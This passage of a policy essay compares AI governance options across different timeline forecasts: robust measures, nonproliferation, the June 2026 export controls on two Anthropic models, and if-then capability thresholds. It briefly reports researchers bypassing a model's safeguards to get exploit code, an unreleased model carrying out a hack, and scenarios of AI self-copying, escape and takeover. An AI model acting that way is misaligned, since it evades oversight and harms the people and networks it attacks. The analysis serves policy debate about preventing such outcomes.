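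In RAND's forecasting study, Sarma and colleagues separate investments that make sense in every scenario from policies that depend on when powerful AI arrives. The first group includes technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, monitoring of trends and forums for international coordination. These would be useful even if the next important systems worked quite differently from today's. Strict near-term safety requirements suit a forecast that powerful AI will come soon, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs suits a forecast that it will come later.

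Sarma and colleagues would also use different evidence to decide when to introduce different policies. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it, so security measures should respond to what systems can do. Help for displaced workers can respond to job losses as they appear, but governments need years to prepare benefits and retraining, so they have to set up these programs before they know how much they will use them.

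### The measures that recur

All four lists include government expertise and safety research. The joint statement and RAND recommend independent evaluation, and CFG wants Europe to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems itself. Support for incident reporting and whistleblower protection comes mainly from Narayanan and Kapoor and from the joint statement. Cyber defence is among the most urgent of CFG's twenty options, but none of them is devoted to biological defence, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss at some length.

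The table below gives the main reason each measure would be useful in three futures.

| Measure | If AI stalls | If progress is gradual | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government expertise | Officials avoid buying tools that do not work | Agencies can revise rules as new uses appear | Ministers have staff who can judge a warning quickly |
| Independent evaluation | Hospitals and police learn how often present tools fail | Regulators can see which risks are growing | Testers may find a dangerous ability before release |
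| Transparency and incident reporting | Agencies notice repeated errors, such as wrongful arrests | Small failures show where a rule is needed | Outsiders learn how far a company has automated its own research |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can expose false claims about a product | Staff can report neglected safeguards | Staff can warn about systems that the company has not released |
| Safety research | Existing products become more reliable | Methods can improve along with the systems | People have a better chance of keeping control, if the results come in time |
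| Cyber defences | Networks are safer from criminals and hostile states | Defenders can keep up with more automated attacks | An AI system that attacks or escapes does less damage |
| Biological defences | Fewer people die in natural epidemics | Terrorists gain less from AI's help | Health services have more time to respond to an engineered pathogen |

The case for biological defence depends least on AI forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that information about biological weapons is already widely available, and that controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether a terrorist learned the method from a chatbot or a website. They add that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics. The case for whistleblower protection also depends little on forecasts, because it costs the state very little.

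Independent evaluation is a harder case, because its value if AI stalls depends on what the evaluators test. A laboratory that tests only whether models can help make weapons would have little to do if models never gained that ability. If it also tested hospital software and facial recognition, the public would benefit however far AI advanced. But the extra work would take staff away from the most dangerous systems, so the broader laboratory might be less useful than the narrow one if progress were rapid.

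A measure can help in every future without being a no-regret policy. Suppose one costs 1 unit and brings benefits worth 0.6 if AI stalls, 3 if progress is gradual and 10 if it is rapid. It helps in all three futures, but if AI stalls it costs more than it brings. Even someone who rules out rapid progress should support the measure unless they think the chance of a stall is above 83%. The case for it is strong but still depends on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say their first three groups of measures will help regardless of the future of AI, which is a weaker claim than saying each measure will be worth its cost.

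Economists and labour researchers are also looking for policies that suit several futures. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, considers whether AI will destroy jobs, change them gradually or create new ones. He argues that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing which is right. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a workshop in July where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations started with two possible futures and worked back to find steps that would be worth taking in 2026 under either one. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine what different combinations of growth, inequality and job losses would mean for US federal debt, taxes and support for laid-off workers.

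### How much the agreement proves

The four lists are less independent than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote one and helped to write another. The RAND study acknowledges feedback from both Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading member of the other camp. Language models drafted most of the study, while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. This doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and agreement between people who expect such different futures is still impressive, but it should not count as four separate findings.

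The scenarios also come from fairly small groups, whose choices affect which policies look robust. For its original set, the Government Office for Science began with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Researchers removed the implausible ones, and experts chose the final five from a shortlist of 13. More than 70 experts took part overall, but they could still share blind spots, and a popular policy might fail in one of the discarded scenarios.

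Scenarios with similar names can test a policy in very different ways. In CFG's takeoff scenario, living conditions improve dramatically and governments may manage to cooperate, although AI systems are hard to oversee. In the Government Office for Science's take-off scenario, companies and countries race, neglect safety and face severe risks from systems that do not act as intended. An AI safety institute could look adequate in the first scenario and hopeless in the second. A robust policy should also work in the harsher scenario, or its supporters should state that they have not tested it there.

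Scenarios also have to describe more than capability. Two of the British scenarios assume that AI progress slows and that, by 2030, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Security measures contain most of the harm in one scenario, but they are less effective in the other, where capable open models spread widely. So even a minister who knew that AI progress would slow would not know how much protection the country needed.

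Some options seem robust mainly because they would be sensible without AI. CFG describes half of its twenty options as cross-sectoral, meaning they reach well beyond AI. Its case for a unified capital market includes the finding that about 30% of Europe's start-ups worth over a billion dollars moved abroad between 2008 and 2021. That is a reason to reform European finance, but it has little to do with uncertainty about AI. Protecting a free press would also be sensible without AI. Such policies belong in a government's plans, but adopting them does not necessarily prepare it for advanced AI.

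A policy is also robust only relative to a goal. CFG asks what would strengthen Europe's position, and the RAND study includes American competitiveness among its aims. More European computing centres may strengthen Europe's position in all five futures without making AI any safer. If the group choosing the policies had aimed to minimise the risk of a catastrophe, it might have kept a different set of twenty policies.

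### Useful in every future, but not enough

A policy can improve the outcome in every future and still leave an unacceptable risk in the worst one. In the earlier example of three policies, building capacity had the smallest maximum regret, but its loss of 45 under rapid progress might still be a disaster. If society is prepared to accept a loss of up to 50, both building capacity and restricting are acceptable in all three futures. If the limit is 40, only restricting is acceptable, and if it is 25, none of the three policies is. Robustness therefore depends on how much harm people are prepared to accept, which a forecast cannot determine.

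Combining measures reduces risk less than their number suggests. Suppose that rapid progress brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that each of the seven measures in the table removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they would reduce the chance to about 4.8%. That would be a great achievement, but the remaining risk would still be far higher than most people would accept when boarding an aircraft. Assuming that each measure removes a tenth of the risk may also be too optimistic, because several of them work only in combination. An evaluator can discover that a model is dangerous, and an employee can report that the company intends to release it anyway, but neither prevents the release unless somebody has the power and the will to stop it.

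In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what everybody should do if it fails. Even if safeguards have an independent 99% chance of stopping each dangerous incident, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 incidents will get through. Mengesha thinks additional effort may do more good if it goes into preparing a response, but does not conclude that prevention matters less.

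He proposes a public registry of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file what they would do, when they would do it and what resources they would commit. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts in the plans before an emergency. A company might lose a bond if it failed to act as promised. These organisations would not need to agree on a forecast, since each can describe its response to an event it considers unlikely. But the registry could not ensure that the promised responses would be fast enough, or that any response would work.

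A country that recovers well from AI accidents may also gain an economic advantage. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries should care about the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting losses from accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 40 a year to accidents, while another starts two years later with the same annual gain but loses only 20. The second country catches up eight years after the first one started, when each has a net total of 480. Jackson expects resilience to matter more as accidents become more serious and spread more easily.

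This gives people who doubt that AI will cause extinction a good reason to invest in resilience. But Jackson's main scenarios lie between abundance and catastrophe, and a country can pull ahead over eight years only if it survives the first serious accident. If an AI system permanently took control from people, there might be no recovery to prepare for. Preventing that may require limits on what companies build, and those limits are robust only if their drawbacks are tolerable in the other futures.

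Plans that rely on periodic review may also adapt too slowly to AI. The Californian water agency could review its plan every five years because rainfall and demand change slowly, but the AI Futures Project changed its view of AI timelines substantially in under three months. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities appeared in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously. A government could also decide in advance what it would do if an indicator changed. Without such arrangements, a plan designed to be adaptable may not adapt in practice.

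### What governments had adopted by late 2026

By late 2026 governments had adopted at least four of the seven measures in some form: in-house expertise, evaluation, transparency with incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both employ specialists and test models. California, New York and the European Union have transparency laws, and California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The other three measures are harder to count as adopted or not, because governments already pay for some safety research and for cyber and biological defences but may not pay for enough.

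The measures they have adopted are often narrower than those the four lists recommend. Publishing a safety plan, as California and New York require, is much less demanding than having independent auditors test a system throughout its training. Some commitments, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, are also voluntary. CFG notes that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the code.

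Mengesha suggests why governments and companies may do too little even when a measure has wide support. Resilience benefits many people a little, while the burden falls on the companies that have to slow down, limit a product or pay for emergency capacity they may never use. In experiments modelled on climate change, participants who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes still contributed much less when they did not know how close the danger was. People who disagree about AI timelines are in a similar position, so they may agree on a list of sensible measures and still fail to fund them.

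## Which policies help under one forecast and do harm under another?

Even if governments took every measure that is worth taking under all the forecasts, rapid AI progress would still pose a serious risk. Stronger restrictions might reduce that risk further, but people who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology think some of these restrictions would make the world more dangerous. The dispute is mainly about *nonproliferation*, policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

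In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a compromise between policies for the two forecasts is unlikely to work. Governments would have to concentrate control of the technology to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but they would have to spread power and access more widely to protect society from people who misuse ordinary AI.

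### Opposite effects of the same measure

The table below shows the main way each of five measures could reduce risk under one forecast and increase it under the other.

| Measure | Less risk if AI becomes far stronger than people | More risk if AI stays an ordinary technology |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on open-weight models | Terrorists and secret projects cannot download a dangerous model | Fewer defenders and outside researchers have good models, and more products depend on the same few |
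| Licensing before release | A regulator can stop an unsafe model before people use it | Smaller developers drop out, criminals ignore the rule, and officials gain power over companies |
| Export controls | Fewer countries can build rival systems, so the leaders have more time for safety | Friendly countries may lose defensive tools, and rivals have more reason to make their own chips |
| Centralised development | A single project has nobody to race and can stop when it finds a problem | One theft or mistake affects everyone, and a few people control the technology |
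| A pause or prohibition | Researchers have time to learn how to control stronger systems | People wait longer for medical advances, economic growth and better defences |

*A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the AI Futures Project's reasons against making the strongest models open-weight, which means releasing their parameters. Anyone with the parameters can easily remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and a secret project could use the model to develop something much stronger. The group is particularly concerned about biological weapons, which are far easier to attack with than to defend against.

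Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model's refusals offer much protection. A criminal who wants to trick an employee can ask a model to collect the employee's public posts and then separately ask for a persuasive email. Neither request looks harmful, and nothing in the second shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the attack whichever model the criminal used.

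Another concern about licensing AI models is reliance on a few suppliers. In the 2000s, many computer worms targeted Microsoft Windows because so many machines ran it. Similarly, if most AI products were built on three or four licensed models, one flaw could expose all of them. Only the licensed companies' own researchers would have the deep access that some safety research needs.

Open models might not be beneficial even if AI progress slowed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes a plateau in which cheap local models could bring resilience and wide access, or open systems could fuel cyberattacks and destroy trust.

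The two camps are closer on export controls. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest intervention but doubt that they keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The AI Futures Project thinks China would be more willing to agree to a joint slowdown while it is behind, so a policy that preserves the American lead could also make a treaty easier to negotiate.

The case for centralised development is the weakest of the five, because it looks dangerous under both forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* warns that even if a company made superintelligent AI safe, a tiny group, or even one person, might control the world's only superintelligent systems for months. A single government project would have the same problem unless outsiders could check and overrule it.

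### The exchange over "extraordinary" intervention

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the essay *AI as Normal Technology* and agreed that the economy still looked normal. US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. He then asked what would follow if the essay was wrong and AI began to improve itself. He cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI improving itself by 2028 at 60%.

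Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal, partly because even its developers do not know what dangerous abilities will emerge. He suggested that this could justify "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They noted that Thompson had not defined the term, and proposed three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

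- It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate, rather than harm that has already occurred or been demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A policy with one of these marks may still be reasonable, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on the scale. They worry much more about licensing and bans on open-weight models, for reasons that include the threat to liberty.

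Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection is that restrictions delay the spread of AI capabilities very little. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, and controlling their spread has still taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. They say that adversaries can match the best models within months, and that the public already has access to models at most a few months behind. A government that wanted to maintain that gap would have to restrict open models, then paid access to hosted ones, and might eventually have to control where researchers can travel.

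They also point to encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This example is favourable to them because encryption is mainly defensive, whereas a model that finds unknown flaws in software can help whoever uses it first.

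Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society harder to attack. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The early internet is a much less reassuring example. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government action might have reduced the damage. They want AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

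They say progress has been lacking because resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. But if governments are too slow to build resilience, recommending it does not protect anyone in the meantime.

### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan do not say how they measured the gap between the best models and the public ones. Other estimates are similar but equally rough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Open-weight models still trailed the best models by months rather than years in late 2026, but an average gap shows little about the gap in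 any particular dangerous ability. A lag of months also matters more when progress is fast, and in spring 2026 the record on METR's measure of task length roughly doubled in less than three weeks.

The evidence on cybersecurity is also less reassuring than it was when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that his company's Mythos Preview model had shown that leading models pose very real risks to cybersecurity, though he has a commercial interest in people believing that his models are powerful. The July hack by an experimental OpenAI model is harder to discount. Older tools find flaws but do not pursue a target for days, as this model did. Limits on release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not released the model, but better-defended networks or tighter security around OpenAI's tests might have.

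The value of a delay depends on how many weaknesses defenders fix during it. Suppose a software company with early access to a new model can fix half of its remaining weaknesses every three months. If attackers get an equally good model six months later, a quarter of the company's original weaknesses will still be open. A hospital with the same early access that needs a year to fix half will still have 71% of its weaknesses. If public funding let the hospital work twice as fast, that figure would drop to 50%. Without early access, both organisations would still have all their weaknesses when attackers got the model.

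Delay and resilience are therefore more useful together than apart. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this when they write that evaluations before release could give defenders more time. Their claim about months is a good argument against permanent restrictions, which would become increasingly hard to enforce, but a fairly weak argument against short ones.

A few months could also matter if the danger is loss of control. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) suggests that if governments fail to agree on a global pause, cautious AI companies should stop together just before superintelligence. They would then use their lead, perhaps two or six months, to work on making it safe, with help from very advanced AI. Alexander calls this plan dangerous and prefers a global pause, but he thinks a better plan would be hard to find if racing continued.

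### The case for a long delay

Supporters of a long delay agree that a country that stops alone gains only a few months of delay, and conclude that the restriction must be global. They also argue that AI has a physical bottleneck. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 leading chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The limit on training would restrict developers immediately, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow. People could still use existing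 models.

The agreement would also restrict research into better AI methods, which its supporters accept is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. If governments kept lowering the thresholds to compensate, they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

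Scher and colleagues would lift the limits once alignment researchers had several years of success and experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders could add conditions, for example on unemployment. The requirement for consensus is a serious weakness. If the two camps' differences persist, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a halt meant to be temporary could become permanent.

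In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a less restrictive plan, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the plan's scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies publish their research but not their models' parameters, and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. This avoids much of the concentration that nonproliferation usually brings.

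In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the plan's writing, explains that the two countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together. They would then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people, keep AIs of that level in guarded data centres, and use them to work on alignment. Once people were very certain that these AIs were fully aligned, they would give the AIs the final say over decisions such as nuclear launches. The world would move on to superintelligence only after that, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if necessary.

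He also explains why the plan does not stop AI for good. The agreement might collapse, as the Iran nuclear deal did after barely two years and the main US–Russian arms treaties did after a few decades. The planners expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing AI chips, but the rest would be enough for a secret project to become dangerous after a decade or so. A longer delay would also leave people exposed to wars and pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, the planners have some sympathy for a complete stop and would prefer one if they thought that the agreement was stable and that stronger AI would not help much with safety.

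Scher and colleagues support building defences but doubt that these will be enough. Engineers may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but attackers could have powerful AI before then, and some weapons may be much easier to use than to stop. The controls on materials and equipment that Kapoor and Narayanan favour are a good defence against a terrorist using a chatbot, but a less convincing one against a superintelligence that could devise weapons nobody had thought to prepare for.

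Both sides also fear authoritarianism. A global halt would involve tracking chips and watching researchers, and governments could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because control of the first superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people. But if no superintelligence is coming, the halt would create the surveillance powers without preventing anything worse.

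The lost benefits depend on the forecast in the same way. Rodriguez and Cox write that under the AI Futures Project's slowdown, the economy would still roughly double every year. Someone who expects growth that fast can accept a delay. Alexander accepts that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything", but thinks the plan would then hardly matter. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the plan would matter, because it would delay those innovations for no reason.

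The two proposals would not be equally burdensome in that case. A ceiling on capabilities restricts nobody if AI never reaches it, whereas a limit of 10²⁴ calculations would block new models even if none could become dangerous. The AI Futures Project's plan would still start with a temporary halt to new training and put nearly all AI chips under inspection. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* calls it regrettable that its planners say little about what happens if AI progress is slow.

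### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so the company cut off all its users, including Americans.

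A report from Amazon prompted the controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic said the method had not exposed any ability unique to its Mythos models, but it added a stronger safeguard. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and all users regained access to both models the next day.

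The order had all three features that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, although the jailbreak gave officials more than a purely theoretical reason to act. Officials were trying to prevent future attacks, restricted a developer rather than the attackers, and acted with little outside scrutiny. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to.

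Much of the damage came from acting so quickly. A rule aimed at foreigners also cut American defenders off from the models, and even selected organisations waited two weeks to get one back. Officials could have foreseen this if they had asked beforehand how Anthropic would identify foreign users. They also did not publish a test that other companies could use to avoid the same treatment. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) found it unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

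Unclear rules also allow political pressure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after release, and raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic in a long-running feud. An article from the James Madison Institute warns that an administration that vets models before release can extract concessions from companies, including on what their models may say. A motive does not prove that officials acted on it, but published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

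Just Security notes that the president's executive order on AI, issued the same month, did not create mandatory licensing and could not have done so without a statute authorizing it. Yet by the end of June the government had restricted Anthropic's models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the government reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for such models in August but did not publish it.

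The episode is weaker evidence against licensing in general, because a law could set out tests, deadlines and appeals. Transformer itself supports letting governments block unsafe releases, as does Anthropic. The episode also shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model within hours and restore it within weeks, neither of which it could have done with an open-weight model. Nobody has shown publicly whether the withdrawal prevented an attack.

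### Ways to reduce the conflict

Delayed release is the most promising compromise, since it gives defenders a head start without permanently withholding the model from everyone else. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-vetted organisations on 26 June. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, only 13 days later. At the rates assumed earlier, the software company could fix about 9% of its weaknesses in that time, and the hospital about 2%. To be useful, a delay would probably have to last months, with early access for hospitals and small utilities as well as large technology companies.

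Longer delays also have drawbacks. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese competitors, and OpenAI does not want government-controlled access to become the long-term default. The damage should be smaller if companies can continue their research during the delay. But because that research continues, delaying release does nothing about a dangerous model inside the company.

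Governments can also narrow a restriction to the activity that worries them. Scher and colleagues would exempt self-driving cars and other specialised systems from the halt they propose. A licensing law could cover only the few models that might help someone build a biological weapon, and leave small developers alone. A narrow rule does less harm if AI stays ordinary, but it will miss dangers its drafters did not foresee.

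Time limits help because a restriction ends unless its supporters can still justify it. A limit of a year or two on a release rule would give legislators a regular chance to weigh the rule's drawbacks against new evidence. An expiry date on an international pause could be dangerous, because countries might spend the final months preparing to race, and they might have far more chips than when the pause began.

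Making a pause easy to reverse has a similar drawback. People who doubt the danger want governments to be able to end a pause quickly, with chips and data centres still intact, but people who fear superintelligence worry that a country could use those chips to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI, although they note that a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. The AI Futures Project proposes placing each country's new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, so that the owner would destroy its chips if the agreement collapsed. This is meant to deter cheating, but a false alarm would be extremely expensive because countries would destroy their own chips.

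Some choices still depend on which forecast a government believes. A government can delay an open-weight release, but it must eventually allow or forbid it. If attackers will soon have equivalent tools anyway, allowing the release helps defenders keep up. The AI Futures Project's default projection puts only two months between AI that outperforms top experts and superintelligence. On that forecast, one release could be enough for a secret project to reach superintelligence.

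Governments face the same difficulty in deciding when to stop training. Kapoor and Narayanan want strong justification before anyone restricts development because of anticipated harm. Scher and colleagues think a halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise also need much more intrusive controls on how people use it. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, which people can support under either forecast. A ban on large training runs cannot wait until people with different forecasts agree, because the evidence that would persuade the doubters might be the dangerous system the ban was meant to prevent.

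## Can rules be tied to what AI proves able to do?

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous may still agree on what should happen once a test shows that it has. An *if-then commitment* is a promise to put a specific safeguard in place if a test shows that a model has reached a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer that finds its model can help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer would then have to tighten its security, control how people use the model and monitor that use in real time.

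Such a rule seems to make forecasts unnecessary. Someone who expects no model to cross the threshold before 2060 can accept it because the safeguard requires almost nothing until then, and so can someone who expects a model to cross it next year, because the safeguard will soon be due. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a proposal intended for nation states, but so far mainly AI companies have adopted it, voluntarily.

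### How OpenAI's thresholds work

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rules in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has two capability levels, High and Critical. If a system reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development. Safeguards against misuse can include training a model to refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick it, and using software and staff to catch malicious users.

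Hacking ability is an example of how a model can cross a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The test was somewhat easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. AISI still thought the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical.

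That rating means OpenAI needs safeguards inside the company as well as for its customers. Safeguards required only at release would have come too late to prevent the July hack by one of OpenAI's unreleased models.

This rule is much vaguer about the safeguards it requires than about the capability that triggers them. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk, although its internal safety advisory group can ask for more evidence. A competitor could adopt the same wording and use much weaker safeguards.

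### The forecasts that are still needed

An if-then commitment works only if the safeguard is ready before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours. Evaluators test the newest model every three months, and work on the safeguard starts when a test shows that a model has crossed a lower threshold. In the worst case, a model crosses that threshold just after a test, and nobody notices for three months. The threshold has to be low enough to allow for progress during those three months and during the time it takes to prepare the safeguard. The table shows the highest threshold that would still be safe.

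| Task length doubles every | Safeguard takes 6 months | Safeguard takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 6 months | 5.7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 3 months | 2 hours | 2 minutes |

(Each figure is 16 hours divided by 2 to the power of the total delay over the doubling time.)

The 16-hour figure is only an illustration, but it shows that work on slow safeguards can hardly be left until a trigger is reached. METR's record was just over three hours in May 2026. At either of the two faster rates, work on a safeguard that takes two years should have started before then, and at the slowest rate it would have had to start within about six weeks.

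The threshold also needs a margin for abilities that tests miss. If better tools would let a model complete tasks twice as long as those it completes in tests, every figure in the table has to be halved.

An if-then rule therefore replaces a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a forecast of how fast one ability will improve over the next nine or 27 months. The shorter forecast should be easier, but not reliably so, since METR's May result already nearly matched the median expert's prediction for the end of the year. People will also still disagree, though less sharply, because those who expect rapid progress will want a low threshold and sceptics will object that it burdens developers whose models are still harmless.

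Somebody also has to predict which abilities will be dangerous. Developers cannot test for a threat that nobody has thought of.

### Different triggers for different policies

Some policies should not wait for a capability test. In a RAND study, Sarma and colleagues match policies to the kind of evidence that should prompt them.

| Policy | What should prompt action | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|
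| Safety and security rules | A demonstrated ability, even in an unreleased model | Access to unreleased models, and staff who can test them |
| Help for workers | Observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity | Money for unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |
| Support for research, training and computing infrastructure | No trigger: support runs continuously | Steady funding |

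Research support runs continuously because programmes and skilled staff take years to develop, and a government that stopped and restarted support with each new forecast would waste much of that effort. For security, Sarma and colleagues would assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They add that an ability matters only if it helps attackers in practice. A model's ability to design a pathogen, for example, might not help attackers who lack the scarce equipment needed to make it.

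The match is weakest for labour policy. Waiting for job losses makes sense if they build up over years, but Sarma and colleagues accept that the losses could come too suddenly for retraining to help, and that there might be no comparable new jobs to retrain for.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) extends if-then rules to public bodies that use AI. Either a new ability or a pattern of incidents could trigger a rule, and the response might be an independent review or the suspension of a system. Xavier proposes that each body review its rules every three or six months. He intends the scheme to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but nobody has yet tried it.

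Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic policy triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations, beaten benchmarks meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They explain that thresholds are hard to set in advance, that people dispute what a milestone means when AI reaches it, and that people cannot foresee the context in which they will have to respond. They would use indicators to structure regular assessments instead of committing governments to particular responses.

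The history is a good reason not to expect governments to react on their own. It is weaker evidence against binding triggers, because no law had required a response to any of those milestones. The US government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June also shows that officials can act within days without a published threshold, and that acting this way can go badly.

Their own examples show how hard it is to write a clear trigger. They suggest that governments should reconsider long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Claude's rewriting of the Bun project looks close to meeting the first trigger, but an engineer supervised it. To apply the second, somebody would have to decide how to measure research, for example by tasks, hours or the value of the results.

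### A free zone with a hard limit

Economists have also asked what form such a rule should take. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a company developing a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The company cannot undo what it has developed. It is more willing to take risks than the regulator, perhaps because it would not bear all the harm or because it is racing rivals. Both learn about the technology as development proceeds, but the company learns more.

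The regulator can tax, subsidise or limit development. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or how much risk it will accept, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result. They find that the company should be free to develop the technology, untaxed, up to a hard limit. The regulator raises the limit when its own information becomes more reassuring and lowers it when that information becomes more worrying.

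The free zone uses the company's private knowledge. The company is less cautious than the regulator, so any discovery that persuades it to stop would have persuaded the regulator too. The hard limit deals with discoveries that reassure the company too easily, a danger Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism".

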